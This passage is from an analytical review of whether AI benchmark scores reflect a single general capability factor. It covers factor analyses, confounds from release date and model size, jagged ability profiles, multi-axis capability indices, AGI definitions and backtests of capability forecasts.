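| Burnell and colleagues | 29 | 27 | 33%, after rotation | 3 |
| Ilić and Gignac | 591 | 12 | about 66% | 1 general, 1 narrower |
| Burnham | those with 8 or more scores | those created since 2023 | about 50% | 1, perhaps 2 |
| Haznitrama and colleagues | 156 | 10 | 75% | 1 |
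| Zeng and Papailiopoulos | 84 | 133 | 78–90%, on parts without gaps | 2 |
| Krakauer | 19 | 5 | 90% | 1 |

Some of the disagreement comes from differences in method. Krakauer used five benchmarks, which tends to raise the first factor's share of the variance, and Burnell and colleagues rotated their factors, which lowers it. The studies also counted dimensions differently. Parallel analysis keeps the components that exceed noise, while Zeng and Papailiopoulos chose the number of factors that best predicted hidden scores. Both rules keep fewer dimensions when data are scarce, because a small but real dimension is then hard to tell from noise. Two may be the most factors that the table can support, since three-quarters of its cells are empty.

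Analysts also have to fill empty cells before they can run an ordinary PCA. Burnham filled each one with a weighted average from the five most similar models. Because these scores are calculated from others in the table, they tend to follow the general pattern and can't reveal an unexpected strength or weakness. This makes the table look more orderly than it would if every model had been tested on every benchmark. It can also make parallel analysis keep too many components if the random tables used for comparison have no gaps to fill.

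Zeng and Papailiopoulos checked their result on parts of the table with no missing scores to fill in. The first component explained 90% of the variance for 42 models on four benchmarks, 78% for eleven models on seven, and 90% for six models on thirteen. But each part has either few benchmarks or few models, and having few of either raises the share of variance the first component explains. Six models can differ from their average in at most five independent ways, so the first component would explain at least 20% of the variance even if the scores were random.

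How one-dimensional the scores look also depends on the subjects tested. Benchmarks for language models mostly test mathematics, coding, science and general knowledge, usually through text. If developers care about all of these, their models will improve at all of them, and a table limited to these subjects will look more one-dimensional than one that also covers video and computer use. This may partly explain why Burnham's share is lower than most. But similar subject matter can't explain all of the agreement. When Zeng and Papailiopoulos hid every other benchmark in the same category as the one they wanted to predict, the prediction error didn't change significantly.

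Differences in size have a similar effect to a narrow choice of subjects. In a table that mixes small and large models, the large ones will score higher on almost every benchmark. In Burnell and colleagues' data, the logarithm of model size correlated with all three factors (0.49 to 0.70). Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, argues that the dominant factor in such studies is often a proxy for size, and he proposes a method that separates size from capability. Ilić and Gignac found that models with more parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, scored higher on the general factor, though the gains shrank as models grew.

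### Later models are better at everything

Differences in release date probably inflate the correlations between benchmarks most. Suppose two benchmarks test unrelated skills, and their scores are uncorrelated among models from the same year. Within each year, the scores on each benchmark have a standard deviation of 5 points, and both averages rise by 20 points a year for unrelated reasons. If an analyst pools equal numbers of models from four successive years, the two benchmarks will have a correlation of 0.95, and one component will explain 98% of the variance.

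Epoch AI warns about this effect in its own correlations. METR's time horizons cover models from GPT-2 XL in 2019 to Claude Opus 4.5 in 2025, and models so far apart would rank in the same order on almost any test. Fiction.liveBench covers only models since December 2024, so its ranking can more easily differ from those of other benchmarks.

Krakauer tried to remove the effect of release date. He used 19 models with complete scores on five benchmarks: MMLU, GSM8K, GPQA Diamond, MATH (competition problems) and HumanEval (short programming tasks). For each benchmark, he fitted a straight line to the scores over time and kept only each model's distance above or below the line. Release date alone accounted for 47% to 72% of the variation in each benchmark's scores. After he removed it, the first component's share of the variation fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations between benchmarks were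 still positive, averaging 0.71, and parallel analysis still kept one component.

So time inflates the general factor in these data but doesn't create it. However, nineteen models are a small sample, and the correction doesn't remove differences in model size. It also assumes steady progress. If scores on every benchmark jumped at the same time, a straight line would miss the jump, and part of the time effect would remain.

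How much this inflation matters depends on the forecast. A single number summarises the shared rise in scores well, which is enough for comparing GPT-4 with a model from 2026. But it isn't enough for predicting whether coding will keep improving if mathematics stalls, because scores in the two could have risen together even if the skills were unrelated.

Krakauer also divided the models by date and ran a separate PCA for each period on four of the benchmarks, without GPQA Diamond:

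| Period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The last period begins with the first reasoning models, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1, which work through a problem at length before they answer. Krakauer suggests that these models introduced a second dimension, separating deep reasoning from broad recall. If he is right, the general factor was strongest in the period when developers mainly made models larger, and a forecaster should trust a single index less from late 2024 onwards.

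But the last group has only four models, and Krakauer notes that he can't confirm a second factor with so few. Random scores for four models on four benchmarks would, on average, give the first component more than half of the variance, so 64% is weak evidence about the structure of their abilities. Saturation is another possible explanation, because the average score on the full set of five benchmarks rose from 59% to 80% between the second and third periods. That leaves smaller real differences between models, so noise accounts for more of the variation in scores.

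The first component's share also depends on which models are compared. When Krakauer added models one at a time to all the earlier ones, the share on the same four benchmarks never fell below 90% and ended at 93%. Both calculations include the newest models, whose scores look one-dimensional when compared with Llama 2's but much less so when compared only with each other's.

His other evidence for specialisation needs a similar correction, because most of it follows from the calculation. After he removed the first component from the five-benchmark data, seven of the ten correlations between benchmarks became negative, with an average of −0.24. He interprets this as specialisation hidden beneath the general factor. But the five benchmarks have almost equal weights, so removing the first component is nearly the same as subtracting each model's average score. Each model's remainders must then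 add up to about zero, so a positive remainder on one benchmark requires a negative one elsewhere. With five benchmarks, this alone produces an average correlation of about −1/4. The pairs that stay positive are more informative. MATH still correlates with GPQA Diamond at 0.59, and GSM8K with HumanEval at 0.53, which suggests that hard reasoning and routine step-by-step work vary partly independently.

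### What a fair test would look like

A fair test would compare models of similar size released within a few months of each other, so that neither age nor size could put one model ahead on every task. It would run every model on every task with the same settings, so that no missing scores had to be filled in. The sample would also need to be much larger than Krakauer's last group, which is difficult because only a few companies build leading models and many smaller models are closely related.

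The tasks used to test for a general component should be unusual, because if developers train their models for mathematics, coding and office work at the same time, scores on all three will rise together whether or not the skills have anything in common. Burnham therefore proposes checking whether scores follow the general component on a benchmark that measures something unusual and that models can't have seen in training. He sees two obstacles. Outsiders don't know what developers used for training, so they can't be sure which tasks are unusual for a model. Also, tests on which the best models do badly attract the most attention, so the best-known unusual tests may not be typical of unusual tests in general.

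Haznitrama and colleagues came close to such a test by adapting three psychological tests for AI models and giving them to ten models from 2025. In Raven's matrices, the test-taker completes a grid of patterns. In a memory task, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening any needlessly, and in a card-sorting task, it works out a rule that changes without warning. A model's average score across the three tests correlated at 0.86 with its average on eleven standard benchmarks. This suggests that the general ranking carries over to tasks that few developers are likely to have trained for.

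Unlike scores on the test as a whole, scores on the picture version of Raven's matrices had a correlation of only 0.09 with the standard benchmarks. They did closely follow scores on ARC-AGI-2, another test of visual patterns, for the six models with results on both. The 0.09 figure is based on ten models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about −0.6 to 0.7. Testing a few dozen models from the same year would narrow that range enough to show whether scores on visual puzzles depart from the general ranking.

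## Do uneven ability profiles count against a single dimension?

An AI model has a "jagged" profile if it does well on some tasks that people find hard and badly on some that people find easy. Visual puzzles are a common example. Critics of single scales often cite jaggedness, but they tend to conflate the claim that models are uneven compared with people with the claim that models have different strengths from one another. Only the differences between models are a problem for a scale that ranks models. Unevenness compared with people becomes a problem if the scale also includes people.

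### Where the phrase comes from

The phrase "jagged frontier" comes from *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, a September 2023 working paper by Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues. They gave realistic tasks to 758 management consultants and let some of them use GPT-4. When GPT-4 could handle the tasks, its users completed 12.2% more of them, worked 25% faster and produced work of 40% higher quality. On a task designed to be beyond GPT-4, its users were 19 percentage points less likely to reach the right answer than consultants without it. The jagged frontier was the boundary between tasks where AI helped and tasks that looked about equally difficult but where it hurt. A related phrase, "jagged intelligence", describes the models themselves. *Where Does Jagged Competence Come From?* (2026) notes that Gans, who built an economic model of this unevenness, credits the phrase to the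 AI researcher Andrej Karpathy.

Models have improved a great deal since GPT-4, but their abilities are still uneven. Gupta's *A Gold-Medal Mathematician That Can’t Read a Clock* quotes Stanford's 2026 AI Index, which found that systems able to win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad read an analogue clock correctly only 50.1% of the time. UA.News' *AI agents failed more than a third of everyday task attempts* reports results from ShellBench, a test in which AI agents deal with emails, calendars and receipts. GPT-6 Astra had the highest score, but it succeeded in all three attempts on fewer than half of the tasks. Across the agents tested, 79.5% of attempts failed to allow for picking up a child from school.

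*Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues, 2026) tested 18 models on 544 elementary prompts, such as counting the coffee mugs in a picture that have no steam rising from them. The best five models got 96% to 98% right on a single attempt, but averaged 85.8% when they had to succeed consistently on repeated attempts and close variants of the same task. Visual perception accounted for 73% of wrong answers across all the models. These figures don't show how often models fail at simple tasks in general, because Kelly and colleagues kept a starting prompt only if at least one of five models had got it wrong at least once.

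### Crossed orderings

Suppose three models and a person take two tests:

| | Test A | Test B |
|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 90% | 30% |
| Model 2 | 80% | 20% |
| Model 3 | 60% | 10% |
| Person | 22% | 95% |

All three models are jagged, since they do badly on a test the person finds easy. Yet one number per model describes them well. If test A has a difficulty of 0 and a slope of 1 in the ECI's equation, and test B has a difficulty of 3.28 and a slope of 0.76, then capabilities of 2.20, 1.39 and 0.41 reproduce all six scores to within one percentage point. The difficulty of test B accounts for the weakness the models share, and the models rank in the same order on both tests.

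Model 1 beats the person on test A but loses to them on test B, so a single scale would have to place Model 1 both above and below the person. No choice of test difficulties and slopes can make this work, because a higher capability means a higher expected score on every test.

In a complete table of scores, only a crossed ordering like this rules out a single dimension. If no two test-takers cross, a modeller can put them in order and draw a rising curve for each test. Logistic curves may still fit badly, but that would be a problem with the choice of curve. To count as evidence against a single dimension, the crossing must also be larger than the noise in the scores. It can disappear as models improve. A later model with 95% on test A and 97% on test B would beat the person on both, so the two would fit on one scale.

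The person's scores in the example are close to real ones. General-Purpose AI Policy Lab's *Mapping AI capabilities to human expertise* lists 22% on GPQA Diamond for people who have or are studying for PhDs in other fields, and 98% on ARC-AGI for a group of science and technology graduates.

### Models tend to be uneven in the same way

In *Uneven Evolution of Cognition Across Generations of Generative AI Models*, Galatzer-Levy, McDuff and colleagues (2026) tested six models from 2023 and 2024 on adapted parts of a standard IQ test, the Wechsler Adult Intelligence Scale. Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 145 on verbal comprehension, at the 99.9th percentile of people, but 81 on perceptual reasoning, at the 10th. The other five models scored below the first percentile on perceptual reasoning.

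They then wrote nine new subtests, most of which go far beyond human difficulty, and gave them to six Gemini models, from 1.5 Flash to 3.1 Pro. These models were uneven too. Gemini 1.5 Pro solved 62% of a set of algebra puzzles in words but only 28% of an equivalent set in pictures. But the six models ranked in nearly the same order on every subtest. Comparing each of the fifteen pairs of models on all nine subtests gives 135 comparisons, and the earlier model beat the later one in only four, each time by one or two questions.

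This is only modest support for a single scale, because successive models from one company are the least likely to change rank from one ability to another. It does show that models can have uneven abilities and still rank in a stable order. Galatzer-Levy and colleagues suggest that slow progress on images reflects a limit in how the models are built, but their latest results weaken that case. Gemini 3.1 Pro solved 97% of the algebra puzzles in both forms, and it scored 80% at spotting what was missing from a picture, up from 63% for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

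*Using profiles of cognitive capability to assess AI suitability for workplace tasks* (2026) reports a similar pattern across eight abilities, with AI systems' profiles differing in overall level but having broadly the same shape. Factual memory, language and social cognition were among the strongest abilities, while planning and object permanence (the understanding that things still exist when out of sight) were among the weakest. The profiles may share a shape because all current models lack the same abilities. *Cognitive Dark Matter* (2026) assumes that uneven profiles come from missing abilities such as metacognition, which lets people monitor their own work and recover from mistakes. If every model lacked metacognition, tasks that require it would be harder for all of them, but the models could still rank in the same order on those tasks as on others.

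Some models do change rank depending on how they are tested. One example is the "Claudiness" that separates Anthropic's models from OpenAI's. Another comes from ShellBench, where only the surrounding software changed. GPT-6 Astra beat Claude Fable 5.2 when both ran in an environment called Pi, but lost to it in Claude Code, Anthropic's own environment. UA.News doesn't report the margins, so the reversal may be small.

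Models with equal index scores can still differ in ways that users notice. In *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb*, Zvi observes that the leading models tie at 62 on Artificial Analysis's index if Claude Fable 5.2 runs slightly below its maximum setting. But he finds that GPT-6.2 Astra solves extremely hard problems while struggling to work out what the user wanted. This is one user's judgement, though he reports that most feedback on Astra is negative.

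### Adding people to the scale

The crossings are much larger between models and people. In its first attempt, the General-Purpose AI Policy Lab added groups of people to Ho and colleagues' scale, treating each group as another model. It left out eight of the 38 benchmarks, ones that people find easy, and got a plausible order. Average humans scored 0.55, domain experts 2.54, level with Gemini 2.5 Pro, and top performers 4.53. When the lab put the eight benchmarks back, average humans ranked above domain experts.

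Average people ranked above expert groups partly because of missing data. Researchers had mostly tested average people on common-sense questions and experts on difficult science, so the groups had few tests in common. When the lab filled some of the gaps with estimated scores, most of the expert groups moved back above average people, though average people still ranked too high.

In September 2026 the lab published its four-axis index, which gives each test-taker four abilities instead of one. Written out, its equation is:

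score(m, b) = g_b + (1 − g_b) × σ(a_b1 θ_m1 + a_b2 θ_m2 + a_b3 θ_m3 + a_b4 θ_m4 − d_b)

Here θ_m1 to θ_m4 are the abilities of test-taker m, and a_b1 to a_b4 are positive weights for how much each ability counts on benchmark b. The benchmark's difficulty is d_b, and g_b is the score that random guessing would earn. A person can now score higher than a model on one of ARC-AGI and GPQA and lower on the other, because the two benchmarks depend mostly on different abilities.

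The lab named each axis after the benchmarks that depend most purely on it. It included nine human groups: average humans, skilled generalists, domain experts, committees of each of these three, top performers, and two groups of high-school students. It forecast when models will overtake these groups by extending the recent rate of progress on each axis.

| Axis | Typical benchmarks | Best models in September 2026 | Forecast |
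|---|---|---|---|
| Fluid Intelligence | ARC-AGI, ARC-AGI-2 | near skilled generalists | reach domain experts by spring 2027, pass top performers by mid-2028 |
| Scientific Knowledge and Reasoning | GPQA, FrontierMath | probably above all nine groups | already passed |
| Agentic Capabilities | SWE-Bench Pro (software), Remote Labor Index (freelance work) | near skilled generalists | pass committees of domain experts by mid-2027 |
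| Legacy QA | OpenBookQA, BoolQ | unknown, since no one has tested them | none |

The earlier one-axis index, which used only technical and scientific tests, gave October 2027 as the single date when models would match top performers. With separate axes, models have already passed top performers on science but are forecast to pass them on puzzles only in mid-2028. The science result is also narrow. On one chemistry test, the best model scored 81% and experts with PhDs in the field scored 43%, but the lab attributes the gap more to breadth of recall than to skill at doing science.

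### How much of the improvement comes from people?

The lab compared the versions by leave-one-out cross-validation, which predicts each score from a fit to all the others. Versions that assigned higher probability to the actual scores received more points, on a logarithmic scale. The four-axis version received about 1,000 more points than the one-axis version, with a standard error of 33, and about 191 more than the three-axis version.

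The comparison puts a single axis at a disadvantage because the lab used the full table, including the human groups and the eight benchmarks that people find easy. The one-axis version therefore had to fit crossings that it can't represent. An index of AI models alone, such as the ECI, doesn't have to fit human scores.

Still, the human scores probably don't account for most of the gap directly. There are only 52 of them, so each would have to contribute about 19 points on average. That would mean the four-axis fit gave the average human score a probability more than a hundred million times higher than the one-axis fit did. Such extreme misses are unlikely because the fit estimates a noise level for each benchmark, so a one-axis version can treat a benchmark with many crossings as noisy. But the extra noise would also worsen its predictions for AI models on that benchmark, so including people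 could hurt the one-axis fit beyond its errors on their own scores. Settling the matter would require comparing one-axis and four-axis fits to the AI models alone, which the lab doesn't report.

The evidence for these particular axes is also weaker than the evidence that more than one is needed. Only 6% of the cells have scores, so many combinations of abilities and weights explain the data equally well. At first, repeated runs of the program settled on two different sets of axes. The lab got a single set only after adding two assumptions. The first was that experts are at least as good as generalists on every ability, and committees at least as good as their members. The second was that new releases in a model family tend to improve on earlier ones. The first assumption rules out in advance the possibility that generalists are better than experts at some things, such as puzzles.

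Even with both assumptions, four of the ten runs put the human groups in different places but fit the scores equally well. In those four runs, the best models are about to pass every human group on the agentic axis but are still below average humans on the puzzle axis. The leading models' positions relative to each other hardly change. The index is therefore a better guide to how models compare with each other than with people.

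The human data are also limited. The average human score on the visual test of everyday physics comes from three volunteers, and one human score on a set of hard mathematics problems comes from a computer science PhD student who didn't especially like mathematics. The lab has no human scores for the three benchmarks that best define the agentic axis, so people's positions on that axis depend on other tests and on the assumed ordering.

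### Definitions of AGI that use a profile

Some researchers define artificial general intelligence (AGI) by a profile of abilities. *A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines it as an AI that can match or exceed the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. The paper uses ten broad abilities from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, a model of human intelligence that psychologists developed from a century of test results. Each ability is worth up to ten points, and a total of 100 means AGI.

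| Ability | GPT-4 | GPT-5 |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |
| Total | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 and GPT-5 both have very uneven ability profiles, but GPT-5 equals or beats GPT-4 on all ten abilities. One number is therefore enough to rank the two models, though it can't show how either compares with a person.

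Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total score can mislead. A system could score 90 with no ability to store new memories, which would severely limit what it could do. They therefore recommend reporting the whole profile, and they describe their equal weights as one reasonable choice among many. A stricter rule would count only a system's weakest ability, but it would give both GPT-4 and GPT-5 a score of zero and so show no progress between them.

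*Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues, 2026), a framework from Google DeepMind, proposes assessing AI systems on ten faculties, including attention, learning, metacognition and social cognition, without combining the results into a total score. It would compare a system on each faculty with a broad sample of adults who have finished secondary school. A system below the human median on even one faculty would have a significant weakness, however well it did on the others. So far, Burnell and colleagues have drawn profiles only for hypothetical systems, because several faculties lack good tests. They also say that researchers still need to show how each faculty relates to performance on real work.

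### What an average can forecast

Defenders of single scales can accept all of this and still argue that an average is useful. Ho and colleagues call their scale an early attempt at joining benchmarks and invite others to improve on it. The defenders have a good argument when the goal is to compare models. If nearly all models are weak at vision and strong at recall, these shared traits largely cancel out when two models are compared. A forecaster can use the average to rank models or estimate when one company will catch up with another, as long as the gaps in average score are larger than the differences in the models' strengths.

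The reply fails for forecasts of when AI will match people at a whole job, because people don't share the models' ability profile and most jobs need several abilities at once. Suppose a job requires two abilities, and a competent worker scores 100 on both. A model that scores 150 and 60 averages 105. If both of its scores rise by 10 points a year, its average passed the worker's six months ago, but its weaker score won't reach 100 for another four years.

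Using four axes doesn't solve this by itself. The lab's equation adds the abilities together, so a strong one can make up for a weak one. The lab also tried a version in which a benchmark requires all its abilities at once, but the fit didn't converge. The additive version may describe benchmark scores well enough and still be wrong for jobs in which a strong ability can't make up for a weak one.

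The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab claimed that models had passed average humans, skilled generalists and domain experts. A reader objected that all three groups are still employable. The lab replied that the result covered only technical and scientific benchmarks, and that expert-level scores don't mean a model can replace experts in their actual work.

Ethan Mollick, who co-authored the consultant experiment, describes uneven performance within one job in One Useful Thing's *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*. He asked Claude Fable 5.2 to do a research project on entrepreneurship. It chose a question, found public data and estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1. On a first reading, Mollick thought the paper was better than he would expect from second-year PhD students. But it ran to 182 pages because the model added an analysis for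 every criticism and never cut anything. The model also hadn't registered its plan in advance, as he had asked it to. He judged the paper unpublishable as it stood, and no person had fully checked the results.

Mollick calls such systems "Jagged AGI". He defines AGI as an AI that is as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks people can do with a computer. He says this excludes most actual jobs, where using a computer is only one task among many. *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026) points out that people may struggle to get useful work from a model, even when its average performance is high, if they can't tell which tasks it will get wrong.

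Lee (2026), in *This robotics concept helps explain the jaggedness of frontier capabilities*, sees the same limits in the wider economy. He calls the past year's progress in programming, mathematics and cybersecurity incredible, but finds that AI isn't close to transforming the work of lawyers, architects or salespeople in the same way. Unlike many people, he doesn't expect massive disruption in those professions in 2027 or 2028. He thinks progress is uneven because skills learned in simulated environments often don't carry over to real ones. If he is right, a general index could keep rising quickly without bringing the date at which AI matches a lawyer or an architect much closer.

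## How well have general indices predicted later results?

Researchers use "prediction" for three different tasks. The first is estimating a score that an existing model is missing, which BenchPress does to within about five points. The second is using an index to predict something outside it, such as a time horizon or a company's revenue. The third is forecasting the results of models that don't exist yet. Only the third directly tests the argument for the construct of general capability, because the forecaster has no results for those models, whereas someone estimating a missing score already knows how the model did on other benchmarks.

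### Predicting time horizons

Ho and colleagues used small samples in their comparison with METR's time horizons. Their index reached an R² of 0.85, and the median single benchmark reached 0.62. R² is the share of variation accounted for, so 1 is perfect, 0 is no better than predicting the average for every model, and a negative value is worse.

They fitted a straight line predicting the logarithm of the horizon from capability, using a random 60% or so of the models with known horizons, and checked it on the rest. The index had roughly 26 models, which left about ten for the check. Single benchmarks had far fewer, because a model counted only if both METR and the benchmark's testers had run it. They excluded 20 of the 38 benchmarks for sharing fewer than five models with METR. For a benchmark with exactly five, the check used only two models.

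Six of the eighteen single benchmarks beat the index, but none had more than 13 models. With so few points, some benchmarks will do very well or very badly by luck. FrontierMath, one of the six, reached an R² of 0.97, but it shared only about ten models with METR, so its score depends on about four held-out models. SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, had a negative R² even though METR's tasks are also about software. GPQA Diamond, a science test, reached 0.75.

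The result is also weaker evidence about forecasting than it looks. The split was random, so the held-out models came from the same years as the others, and the test did not require extrapolating to later years. Both quantities also rose steadily over time, so a model's release date alone would probably predict its horizon quite well. Release date is a harder baseline to beat than the median benchmark, and forecasters always have it.

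The fitted line gives the abstract scale a practical meaning, because a gain of 0.19 units, or about 4.5 ECI points, corresponds to a doubling of the horizon. Epoch AI gives a similar rule of thumb of 5 points per doubling, but says only that it held roughly when the index was launched.

### Predicting revenue

The AI Futures Project, the group behind the *AI 2027* scenario, links the index to money. In a 2026 update to its forecasts, it reports that the annualised revenue of the leading AI developer has grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points:

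revenue = R × 10^(g/15)

Here R is the revenue at some starting date and g is the number of ECI points gained since then. By this rule, revenue doubles about every 4.5 points, as the time horizon does.

That match is weaker evidence than it sounds, because while the ECI rises in a straight line, anything that grows exponentially will fit a rule of this form, whether or not capability drives it. The rule can only be tested when the ECI changes pace. Epoch AI estimates that the frontier rose by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. Under the rule, revenue should therefore have grown by a factor of about 3.4 a year before that date and 10 a year after it. The AI Futures Project says that Anthropic's revenue grew tenfold a year for several years. If those years include 2023, a constant yearly growth rate fits Anthropic's revenue better than the ECI does, though the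 rule is meant for whichever developer leads.

The group prefers to base its revenue forecast on the ECI rather than the date, so that the forecast will respond if data-centre construction slows down or AI starts to speed up research. But it acknowledges that the rule leaves out other influences on revenue, such as profit margins and how much computing power companies set aside for customers. It also expects growth to slow soon, and uses a median of five- to sevenfold a year. The rule alone would give tenfold, with the ECI rising by 15 points a year. Much of the near-term forecast therefore comes from judgement rather than the index.

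### Predicting tasks a model hasn't taken

Earlier scaling laws predicted a model's benchmark scores from its size or training computation. In 2024 Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto proposed "observational scaling laws", which use the model's measured abilities instead. They ran a principal component analysis on benchmark scores, and the first component explained about 80% of the variance. They then used the top three components to predict scores on other tasks with a logistic curve.

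Within a family of models built in the same way, these components rise roughly linearly with the logarithm of training computation, so a forecaster can test a family's small models to predict how a larger one will do. The method can't forecast a family that doesn't exist yet because, as Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) point out, someone must first test models from the family on several benchmarks.

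Kearns tried to improve on these laws with his structured capabilities model. It treats each of a model's abilities as partly a result of its size:

ability = w × log(size) + remainder

The weight w measures how strongly size affects that ability, and the remainder covers everything else that affects it. He fitted this to 4,395 models and 19 tasks from BIG-Bench Hard, a collection that includes logic puzzles, date questions and sarcasm detection. For each task, he hid its scores and estimated the models' abilities from the other eighteen. He then used the lowest 80% of scores on the hidden task to learn how scores depend on those abilities, and used that relationship to predict the highest 20%.

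When Kearns predicted the highest scores, his average squared error was 3.56 using size alone, 1.47 using observational scaling laws and 1.16 using his own model. (He measured errors on a scale that stretches out scores near the floor and ceiling, so these aren't percentage points.) Measured abilities clearly predict better than size, but the evidence that Kearns's model beats observational scaling laws is weak. It won on 12 of the 19 tasks, and if each method were equally likely to win each task, it would win at least that many 18% of the time. His own significance test gave a p-value of 0.64, meaning that equally accurate methods would often show a gap this large by chance. About 70% of the gap comes from one task, on working out when a person could have done something. Without that task, the average error is 0.89 for Kearns's model and 0.99 for observational scaling laws.

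If the improvement is real, it still may not come from separating size from ability. Unlike the older method, Kearns's also allows for measurement error and estimates abilities from the stretched scores instead of the raw ones. The stretching seems to matter a lot. With raw scores and no size term, one factor explained 72% of the shared variance. With stretched scores and still no size term, no single factor dominated, and the three largest explained 41%, 37% and 14%. Adding the size term barely changed those shares, to 41%, 36% and 14%.

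The test is limited as evidence about a single measure of general capability, mainly because both methods used five dimensions. It also estimated the strongest models' abilities from their scores on the other eighteen tasks, which a forecaster wouldn't have for future models.

### A backtest of six methods

Pimpale and colleagues ran a backtest that comes much closer to real forecasting. They wanted to predict the best score on a benchmark at a given time, starting from either a release date or an amount of training computation. For each starting point, they tried three routes to the score:

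- directly
- through the first principal component of the models' scores on several benchmarks
- through the models' Elo ratings on the Chatbot Arena leaderboard

This makes six methods. The direct methods fit a logistic curve to the "frontier" models, those that beat every earlier model (or every model trained with less computation). The indirect methods first fit a straight line that predicts the general measure from the date or computation, again using frontier models. They then fit a logistic curve that predicts the benchmark score from the general measure, using all the models.

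The data were 38 language models and six benchmarks, including GPQA, difficult competition mathematics and a test of following instructions. Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They fitted each method to the first group and predicted the second, then fitted it to the first two and predicted the third, and finally used the first three to predict the fourth. They counted only the errors on frontier models. The table shows the typical error in percentage points (the root mean square, which gives large misses extra weight):

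| Route to the benchmark score | From training computation | From release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Through Elo | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| Through the first component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The best method used release date to forecast the first component, then used that component to forecast results. Its error was about a third smaller than that of forecasting results directly from release date. This is the most direct evidence for the argument, since a general measure improved forecasts for models that the method had not seen. But using Elo as the general measure made forecasts from training computation much worse.

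The differences between methods are also uncertain because there were few frontier models to predict and some test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues say they have little evidence on how the methods perform over longer periods, where, according to the argument, a general measure is most needed.

They also ran an easier test, predicting a new model's benchmark score when they already knew its general score. They left the target benchmark out of the first component so that it couldn't help predict itself. Across all the models, the error was 6.8 points with the first component and 8.0 with Elo, compared with 10.2 with training computation and 14.6 with release date. A model's other results predicted its benchmark score much better than its release date did, but those results aren't available until the model exists.

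### Forecasts for January 2026

Pimpale and colleagues then forecast scores on three benchmarks for AI agents. SWE-bench Verified tests software repair, Cybench tests hacking, and RE-Bench tests research engineering. Human experts score 1 on RE-Bench. The forecasts predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo. This method had come second in the backtest, but they chose it because most leading models have an Elo rating, while many lack scores on the benchmarks needed to calculate the first component.

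They made two forecasts each for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench. The lower one assumes that the model runs in simple software that lets it use a command line, run Python and edit files. The higher one assumes the best software anyone has built around a model for that benchmark. For RE-Bench, they had only METR's results, which METR obtained without much tuning.

| Benchmark | January 2026, simple software | January 2026, best software | Expected date of a high score (95% interval) |
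|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified | 54% | 87% | 90% in March 2026 (October 2025 to September 2027) |
| Cybench | 55% | 66% | 90% in December 2026 (April 2026 to April 2029) |
| RE-Bench | 0.73 | none | 1 in December 2026 (August 2025 to May 2033) |

The dates for SWE-bench Verified and Cybench assume the best software.

Faulty tests in SWE-bench Verified also undermine the 87% forecast, and no capability index could have fixed that. In February 2026 OpenAI published an audit of 138 problems that models often failed, and found that at least 59.4% of them, or about 82 of the benchmark's 500 problems, had tests that rejected correct solutions. If correct solutions can't pass any of those tests, the highest legitimate score is about 84%, which is below the forecast. Pimpale and colleagues had assumed a ceiling of 100%. The audit also found that leading models had seen some of the problems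 in training, which could raise their scores. A result close to 87% would therefore not have shown that the forecasting method worked.

The forecasts also depend heavily on the software around the model. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified in the simple set-up used for the 54% forecast, but 62.2% in the best public one. This 29-point gap is more than three times the typical error of the best method in the backtest. A public leaderboard therefore can't show whether the 54% forecast was right; that would require testing newer models in the same simple set-up. On Cybench the two forecasts are closer together, probably because developers had put much less work into that benchmark. If they have since put in more, the 66% forecast could be too low even if the models improved exactly as expected.

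The RE-Bench forecast's interval for when AI will match experts runs until May 2033, so almost nothing that happens in the next few years would count strongly against it.

### The index's own trend

Forecasting the ECI itself avoids the problems of any one benchmark. The best score barely changed at first, going from 126.2 with GPT-4 in March 2023 to 126.5 with Claude 3 Opus almost a year later. It rose to 130 with Claude 3.5 Sonnet in June 2024, then climbed much faster, to 142.7 with o1 in December 2024, 150 with GPT-5 in August 2025 and 162.5 with Claude Fable 5 in June 2026. Epoch AI puts the pace at 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024, compared with 6 points a year for models without reasoning.

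The apparent plateau is uncertain. GPT-4's 90% interval runs from 120.8 to 130.1 and Claude 3 Opus's from 122.1 to 128.9, so the data are also consistent with a modest rise or a slight fall.

Ho and colleagues extrapolated from the trend up to the start of September 2024 and found that it slightly underestimated progress over the following year. They chose that date, just before reasoning models arrived, to make the test as hard as possible. Every model that later advanced the frontier was a reasoning model.

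Whether the miss counts as slight depends on where the trend begins. A straight line through the five record-setting models from GPT-4 to Claude 3.5 Sonnet, using the scores in Epoch AI's current table, rises by only 2.3 points a year and reaches 131 in August 2025, when GPT-5 scored 150. LLaMA-65B came out less than three weeks before GPT-4, and its score of 109.7 was the highest in the table at that point. If the trend includes it, the line rises by 9.3 points a year and reaches 140. That is still ten points too low, or about eight months of progress at the later pace.

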